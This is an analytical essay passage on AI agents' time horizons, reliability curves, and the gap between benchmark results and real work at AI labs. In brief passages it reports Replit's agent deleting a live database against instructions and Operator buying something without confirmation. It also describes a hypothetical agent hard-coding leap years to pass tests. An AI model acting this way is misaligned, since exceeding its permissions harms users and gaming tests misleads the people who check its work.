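Critics propose continual learning as the remedy, in which an agent's weights keep changing as it works. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a model on one new example after another damages what it learned earlier. When asked about progress, Javed agreed that two products from Cursor, a maker of coding software, were working examples. As he understands it, Cursor avoids the problem by collecting data from many users and updating the shared model in one batch. This improves the product for everyone, but it doesn't let one customer teach a copy of the model something specific.

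Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error changes with that weight. Training would also learn the step sizes and leave most of them tiny, so that a new example would change only the weights relevant to it. The other part is continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding units with random weights to the network. Ordinary training starts with random weights but gradually loses the variety they provide, which leaves the network less able to learn.

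This is still a plan for large models. Javed doubts that developers could apply these algorithms to an existing model, so they would probably have to train a new one from scratch, and he expects results to get worse before they get better. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try it, and Sutton hopes to combine the two parts of the cure within a couple of years. Silver has left Google DeepMind to start another company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round (*Era of Experience*, 2026).

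Patel thinks developers might do something similar with language models, for instance by letting a model decide when to train itself on what it has seen. Researchers have told him that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, works badly. In December 2025 he expected a lab to release something called continual learning within a year, but thought matching people could take another 5 to 10 years.

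Agents keep written notes, which work well for facts, such as the date format a client prefers. Notes are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a macrophage on one lab's slides.

Each benchmark run starts afresh, so benchmarks rarely test learning over months, and scores can keep rising without it. But longer tasks will make memory more important. By AISI's figures, a task that takes a person 200 hours would use at least tens of millions of tokens, far more than current models can take in at once. An agent would have to work from notes and summaries of its earlier work. If these leave out too much information, time horizons will stop growing until developers find a better way for agents to remember.

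## Reliability on long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more to remember and more chances to make a fatal mistake. Marcus says that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI, and that a chart that requires only 50% success, as METR's does, doesn't address it. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

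METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, on which it is hard to time people accurately. Broken tasks would also distort the result more. Estimates of horizons at high reliability therefore rely on theories of how agents fail.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest theory comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a minute is the amount of work a person does in that time. Statisticians call this chance, given success so far, the hazard rate. If half of all attempts survive the first h hours of work, half of those survive the next h hours, and so on. The chance of completing a task of length t is then:

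p = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive element, in that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional h of task length. The 80% horizon is therefore h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is about h/70. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Reducing the failure rate by another factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times shorter, so the 99.9% horizon would be 83 seconds.

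A constant failure rate would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. An agent with a 50% chance of completing the first day's work would have a 25% chance of completing both days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. His curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

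### Why the measured 80% horizons are shorter

Naam reports an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with the 5.2 hours that a constant hazard rate predicts. The gap was proportionally much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. Given its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder reports 27 minutes. Among the earlier models that Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts that they would be about 3 times shorter.

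Each estimate of an 80% horizon is uncertain, but these all miss in the same direction. Agents fail short tasks more often than they would if their hazard rate were constant.

Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a curve with a hazard that can change as the task goes on. It is called a Weibull curve, and in terms of the 50% horizon it is:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k equals 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1, in which case an agent that gets through the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with the best between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37, which he took to mean that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

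This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he put the typical k for agents at about 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete 20% of 64-hour tasks if k were 0.6, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But with k at 0.6, its 99% horizon would be under a minute.

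The table shows what several curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Two of the curves are set to match Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, matched to 4 hours | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull curve, matched to 4 hours (k = 0.82) | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
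| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. Ord notes that the 99% horizon from the Weibull fits is a twentieth of that from the logistic fits, and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves on very easy tasks, where an agent might fail once in 10,000 attempts, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

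### Falling hazard or mixed difficulty

A value of k below 1 can result from differences between tasks, so it doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. The agent would complete 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 8% on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 36% because it still does well on the easier tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

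Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't confirm or rule it out, however precise the curve is. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding in two runs of a task is exactly as hard as succeeding in one run of a task twice as long. Requiring two successes should therefore shift the success curve by one doubling of task length. A hazard that falls during the task would shift it by more than one doubling, and a rising hazard by less.

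In METR's newer data, the median shift across 20 models was about two thirds of a doubling, and no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one. Zhao therefore found no evidence that the hazard falls. On METR's older suite, however, the evidence suggested a rising hazard for five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5. This could be because mistakes compound, or just because the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them.

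The second finding is fragile. It disappears on the newer suite when Zhao uses only tasks for which METR timed people, and it depends on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao checked it. It gives good reason to doubt that the hazard falls, but only weak reason to believe that it rises.

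An 80% horizon of 4 hours is an average over all the tasks in METR's suite. A low figure may mean that the agent is erratic on every task, or that it is dependable on most short tasks and almost always fails a few. The difference matters to anyone who uses agents for one kind of work. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

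### Small gains per step

The arithmetic that makes long tasks look hopeless also makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count steps instead of minutes. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake is fatal, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall success rate s is:

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% length is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. A test of single steps would show the rise from 99% to 99.5% as a gain of half a percentage point, and progress might seem to have almost stopped.

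This is Ord's model in different units, although people cite the two for opposite conclusions. Halving the chance of error doubles the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons. Steady reductions in error would therefore bring high reliability after a delay, without a separate breakthrough.

Neither version includes recovery from mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps are fatal, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making 90% fewer mistakes.

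Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

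The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, very large models stayed nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record wasn't the main problem for them. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and more wrong answers lowered it further. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

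Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce the correct result instead of the most likely continuation.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, couldn't manage more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made a mistake about once in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about once in 540.

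The experiment shows that models can fail a task just because it is long, and that a change in training can remove one cause of this. It doesn't directly measure agents at work, though. A real agent would write a short program to do the sum, and it could go back and correct a mistake, which the test doesn't credit. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent tasks. But today's leading agents all reason before acting, so self-conditioning probably explains less of their failure than it did for models without reasoning.

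### Eight successes in a row

People who use an agent to process refunds want it to work every time, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, measures this consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

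If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. A company could use the second agent safely once it knew which tasks not to give it.

On METR's tasks, an agent's repeated runs of the same task end the same way more often than they would if the runs were independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% under independence. Zhao also cites an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes out of four makes the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. An agent with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would then have a horizon of a little under an hour.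 Under a constant hazard, four successes would be as hard as one success on a task four times as long, and the horizon would be 34 minutes.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of consistency. The Princeton team includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team excluded the other 24 airline tasks because they had faulty answers or ambiguous instructions.

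Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the formats of tools and data, and made tools fail a fifth of the time. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded |
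| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score averages the first three groups. It rose only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents handled tool failures well but could still fail when somebody reworded the request.

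Newer models did improve on some measures. They broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Their confidence also matched their average success rate more closely, but users still can't tell from it which answers to check. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence when it fails as when it succeeds. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

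The small rise in the overall score partly reflects how the researchers define reliability. They deliberately separate it from accuracy. If p is the share of runs that pass a task, the task's consistency of results is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 on a task if it passes all five attempts or fails all five, and 0.36 if it passes four. Its score therefore falls when it goes from always failing a task to passing it four times in five, although most users would welcome the change. The overall score also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by different routes on different runs, which matters to an auditor but often not to a customer. An agent that already copes with nearly every tool failure has little room to improve its score for handling them.

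So the study is good evidence that accuracy and consistency don't automatically rise together. It is weaker evidence that agents have barely become more dependable in the everyday sense, and neither benchmark consists of day-long tasks like those in METR's suite. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different results.

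### A lag or a slower climb

Horizons at high reliability could be growing at the same rate as the 50% horizon with a delay, or they could be growing more slowly. If the success curve keeps its shape as models improve, every horizon grows at the same rate and the delay is a fixed number of doublings. If the curve becomes shallower, horizons at high reliability fall further behind.

Kwa and colleagues found that, for models up to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Witkin, who rejects most of what people infer from METR's chart, agrees that the two improve at similar rates, though the 80% horizons are much shorter. Later measurements are noisier. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below are the ones Ord used.

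| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | roughly 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 |

Opus 4.5's results seemed to show the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, but the ratio between them returned to its earlier level with Mythos Preview a few months later. Both horizons grew about 16-fold from the first model in the table to the last, though METR changed its task suite during that period. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is much longer than 16 hours, the 80% horizon has in fact grown more slowly than the 50% horizon.

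The fitted curves also suggest a lag. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but Hamilton found no clear relation between capability and k, the parameter that sets the curve's shape. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been so close.

The lag can still last months or years. A fourfold gap is two doublings, which take 14 months at the old rate of one every seven months and about 7 months at METR's latest estimate of one every 3.6 months. In Ord's constant-hazard model, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about four years at the old rate. At the new rate, it would trail by just under two years, or about three if k is 0.6. The successors of an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time in early 2026 would then complete them 99% of the time in 2028 or 2029, provided that the trend continues and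 the curve keeps its shape far beyond the range that anyone has measured.

The 80% horizons fit a lag better than a slower climb. Marcus is right that we can infer little from this about 99% horizons, where a different kind of failure could dominate. For instance, an agent might misread one request in a hundred, however short the task, and making fewer mistakes per step wouldn't fix that.

### When failure is affordable

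An agent that often fails can still be worth using if a person can easily spot the failure before anything irreversible happens. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone, and suggest that coding assistants spread so widely despite their unreliability because they are the first kind, with a programmer reviewing the code before it takes effect.

Suppose a task takes a person H hours, an agent succeeds at it with probability p, and checking the agent's attempt takes c hours. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the attempt is bad, using the agent takes c + (1 − p)H hours of the person's time on average, so it saves time when c is less than pH. With a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task, checking has to take less than 8 hours. That is easy when a test suite does most of the checking, but much harder for research, where a reviewer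 may need to redo a good part of the analysis to find the flaw.

Checking part-way through helps even more. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 16-hour half-life completes a 64-hour project about once in 16 attempts, so each success takes roughly 1,000 hours' worth of attempted work. If somebody can divide the project into sixteen 4-hour parts and check each one, the agent passes a part 84% of the time and needs only about 76 hours' worth of attempts to finish the project. This gain depends on the checks catching flaws, because a missed flaw in an early part can spoil all the later ones.

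Retrying a task works only when the agent's failures are partly random. When an agent fails the same task every time, the user has to change the instructions, use another model or do the task themselves.

Checking and retrying don't help once an agent has caused damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. METR's horizons barely measure this kind of risk because very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, as METR acknowledges in a passage that Witkin quotes.

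High volume makes the problem worse. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day with 99% success gets ten wrong, and no one knows which ones they are. A company can have a person approve each refund the agent prepares, but then the saving again depends on how long each check takes.

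## From benchmark tasks to real work

An agent that processes refunds has to deal with customers who leave out details, change their minds and complain about wrong charges, but benchmarks contain little of this. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it said the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. It noted that models were improving very quickly in some sense but still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Since then, researchers have tested agents in conditions closer to real work, and two AI developers have published how often agents succeed at tasks set by their own staff.

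### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR lists five differences between its tasks and real ones in its 2025 paper, which Witkin quotes. A program grades every METR task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't cooperate or compete with other agents. It seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The environment stays much the same unless the agent changes it.

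In METR's file-conversion task, the agent has all the example files it needs, and nobody uses the result. An employee with the same job might find that the only person who knows one of the rules is on holiday, or that another team is about to change the source format. If the employee gets the dates wrong, the accounts department may send out wrong invoices before anyone notices. It might even be best to ask whether anyone still needs the files. Writing the script takes 56 minutes in either case, so the task's length doesn't reflect these difficulties.

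METR tried to measure such differences within its own suite by defining 16 "messiness factors" and using them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. On the messier half of these tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR itself says the messier tasks are more like real software work.

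That is a fair point about how good the models were in early 2025, but it applies less to the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found that scores rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. But even METR's messiest tasks were self-contained and automatically graded, so they only partly resembled an ordinary job.

Benchmarks also score each answer separately, whereas in real work an error can spread to other work that depends on it. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It revised 14 others the same day.

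A benchmark task also nearly always has a solution, so an agent seldom has to decide that an idea isn't worth pursuing. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR in interviews that most of the human effort went into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder.

When the goal is completely clear, agents can do better than their time horizons suggest. The projects Cotra cites, such as the C compiler, were enormous but had very precise specifications. So benchmark tasks differ from jobs partly in how much someone has specified before the agent starts, which time horizons don't measure.

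### When people judge the result

SWE-bench counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's tests, but the project's maintainers have other requirements. In the earlier example of a calendar program that crashes on 29 February, an agent could stop the crash by listing every leap year until 2040. This would pass the hidden tests, but a maintainer would ask for a fix that also works after 2040. Maintainers also reject code that duplicates an existing function, changes unrelated files or is too hard to read.

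In a study published in March 2026 and linked from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had maintainers review AI-written repairs to their own projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, for agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified would produce acceptable code for about 40% of the problems.

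The comparison is hard on the agents because it gives them no chance to revise their code in response to comments, as human contributors usually can. The result shows how much work can remain after the tests pass, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what agents could do with feedback. Some of SWE-bench's tests also reject correct solutions, so maintainers would presumably accept a few repairs that the benchmark counts as failures.

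The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch the best agent, Manus, met that standard on only 2.5% of projects, although GPT-5 already had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's suite. That score is now old, and even Marcus's prediction that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20% left room for a large improvement.

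### Timing developers with and without AI

Another approach is to measure whether AI saves people time. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

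The slowdown result is now dated. The best models at the time had horizons of about an hour, and these developers were the hardest people for an agent to help because they already knew the code. But the trial is still a reason for caution about self-reports. When staff at Anthropic rate themselves as 12 times as productive with AI, they could be overestimating the gain, as these developers did.

In February 2026, METR reported newer data suggesting that recent models do speed developers up materially. It also concluded that this kind of trial no longer gives a reliable figure, because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it.

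This selection hides part of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for five of them. Using AI throughout would cut 20 hours of work to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves three of those five tasks out of the study, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the speedup in its raw data.

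Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who needs two hours for each of three tasks might give all three to agents and finish them together after four hours. Each task appears to have taken four hours instead of two, although the developer has done six hours' work in four. METR has been exploring other methods, including automatic analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

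The trial and its follow-up measure the time an agent saves, which, unlike a time horizon, also depends on how easily people can check the agent's work. So a rising benchmark score is consistent with a slowdown in the same year. Converting a score into hours saved requires knowing who is using the agent and how.

### How OpenAI's agents do on OpenAI's work

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real tasks. In November 2026, it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

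| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are tasks that researchers wanted done, so the figures are more relevant to real work than benchmark scores are. But success is harder to measure, because nobody wrote an answer key for each task and OpenAI had to work out afterwards whether the agent had succeeded.

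OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, in September. It used an AI system, which it called an "agentic classifier", to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. The success rates covered only tasks for which the classifier could find a definite outcome. OpenAI also dropped any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Excluding the uncertain cases could substantially distort the success rate. If the classifier could judge only 60 of 100 sessions, and the agent succeeded in 46% of those, the success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The uncertain cases probably also include much of the open-ended work that benchmarks leave out.

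The September figures counted tasks as successful even if a researcher had stepped in, and researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November figures count only unaided successes and use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Joining the two sets into one trend would therefore be a mistake.

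Counting only unaided successes can be too strict, since a researcher may step in to save a few minutes or because the plan has changed. It can also be too generous. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A researcher may find such a mistake weeks after the classifier has recorded a success.

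Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from EconoTimes, TechRadar and the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows cover broad categories and others cover a single type of task.

| Work at OpenAI, August to October 2026 | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
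| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

The code for running models ranks at the bottom, well below communication, even though engineers can test the code's output and measure its speed, while communication has no automatic test. The classifier may in effect apply different standards to the two, since code that crashes has clearly failed, but a progress report may count as a success if the researcher sends it. The code for running models is also part of a large private system, where a small change can break something elsewhere. An automatic test doesn't seem to be enough to make a real coding task easy.

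### What changing delegation does to the trend

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices have changed. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has warned that its figures therefore don't isolate improvements in the models.

The effect could be large. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, as in the table. If researchers give it 10% monitoring tasks and 90% serving-code tasks, its overall success rate is 30%. If they later raise the share of monitoring tasks to 40%, the rate rises to 47%, even though the agent has not improved at either kind of task.

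Something like this may have happened. Between January and August, OpenAI saw agents used notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. Researchers probably also learned which requests to avoid and how to word the others.

But people also give better models harder work, which lowers the success rate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among users with personal accounts, the share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI did, removes some of this effect but can't remove all of it, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

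The models almost certainly improved, since their scores rose on every broad benchmark over the same months. But the doubling from 23% to 46% is not a reliable measure of how much they improved, and it is unclear whether it overstates or understates the improvement.

### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong about real work. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, while agents at Google succeed at that rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

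Naam compares these lengths with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose points he converts into 80% horizons using his own rule of thumb. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures. Part of his benchmark trend is based on METR's measured value for Mythos Preview, which was four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's real figure. The rest of the 33-fold gap comes from extending the trend to newer models.

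OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. If the 2–4-hour tasks are treated as three-hour tasks, and the hazard rate is constant as described in the section on reliability, a 46% success rate implies an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, more than three times as long as Naam's figure. Under the same assumptions, however, agents would complete only 21% of six-hour tasks, while OpenAI reports 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

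So success falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard implies. Many failures must have little to do with length, such as those caused by a researcher's ambiguous request or a broken tool, which can spoil a ten-minute task as easily as a six-hour one. A logistic curve like METR's that passes through both of OpenAI's October figures gives an 80% horizon of 17 minutes, and a Weibull curve through them gives 10 minutes. Naam's 16 minutes is therefore quite plausible, even though OpenAI's two bands are far from the lengths where agents succeed 80% of the time.

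The gap is smaller at 50% success. Both curves put the October horizon at about 2 hours 20 minutes, while METR's trend line was then at roughly 37 hours, 16 times as long. Naam's choice of 80% makes the gap look about twice as large, though 80% is arguably closer to the success rate an employer would want.

Much of the gap may arise because the two sides measure different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference when it compared contractors and maintainers, and that range would leave a gap of about twofold to sevenfold.

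This correction is right only if OpenAI's three-hour estimate is for a researcher who already knows its code, since METR's contractors would need much longer for the same task. If the estimate is for a competent programmer who is new to the code, as in METR's tests, it already includes that extra time, and the correction would count it twice.

The second reply is that some failures are not the agent's fault. Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The size of that allowance matters a lot, because if one task in ten were impossible, the logistic estimate would rise from 17 minutes to 28 minutes for the remaining tasks. But dealing with unclear requests is part of most jobs. A good employee asks what the request means, so an employer judging whether an agent can replace some of that employee's work should include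 those cases.

METR's November finding about costlier tasks also narrows the gap, because agents' results on those tasks were reportedly closer to OpenAI's figures. If most tasks inside an AI company are the costlier kind, the older suite overstated how well agents would do on them.

These replies explain a good part of the 33-fold gap, possibly most of it, but METR's hours still shouldn't be read as hours of an employee's work. OpenAI's success rates, despite all their faults, are a better guide than the time horizon to what an agent will finish unaided at OpenAI this month. The replies also don't address Naam's claim about growth, which matters more for forecasts. He accepts that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would close that gap in about two years if their performance at work grew as fast as their scores.

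### Work that needs judgement

The tasks discussed so far have definite outcomes. In its November update, METR also tested work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Kinniment and colleagues chose evaluations for their relevance to automating AI research, and Newsroom America describes two of them, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

In the first, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This work has no answer key. The designer has to find an ability worth measuring, think of a task that isolates it, and foresee how a model might cheat. Researchers can learn nothing from a badly chosen evaluation, even if it runs perfectly.

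METR's staff reportedly considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the bar is a competent design rather than one METR would use. On that reading, the models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing of practical value to METR. If the bar was usefulness, one of the statements must be wrong or refer to a different set of models.

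In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for research because someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one will have trouble choosing what to work on. It also matters for training because model judges are supposed to supply the rewards for open-ended work, and models trained on those rewards would learn the judges' mistakes.

In interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints about their own agents, criticising their research judgement and the amount of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce important ideas about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better at coming up with ideas.

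Neither the benchmark nor the interviews show how fast judgement is improving. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but it has no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

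### A constant lag or a widening gap

Forecasters can account for the gap between benchmarks and real work by pushing their dates back a fixed amount, as long as agents improve at both equally fast. If agents improve more slowly at real work, the gap grows, and forecasts based on METR's chart become steadily less useful. Naam calculated that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October, so he believes the gap is growing.

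The logistic and Weibull curves can be fitted to OpenAI's March figures as well as its October ones, with the two bands again treated as tasks of three and six hours.

| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 37 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

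At METR's latest rate, horizons should have grown 3.8-fold in those seven months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold on the logistic curve, which supports Naam, but it tripled on the Weibull curve, which is nearly as fast as METR's trend. Both curves pass exactly through all of OpenAI's figures, so we can't tell from those figures which curve is right. The curves disagree about tasks of a few minutes, which are far shorter than those in the table's bands.

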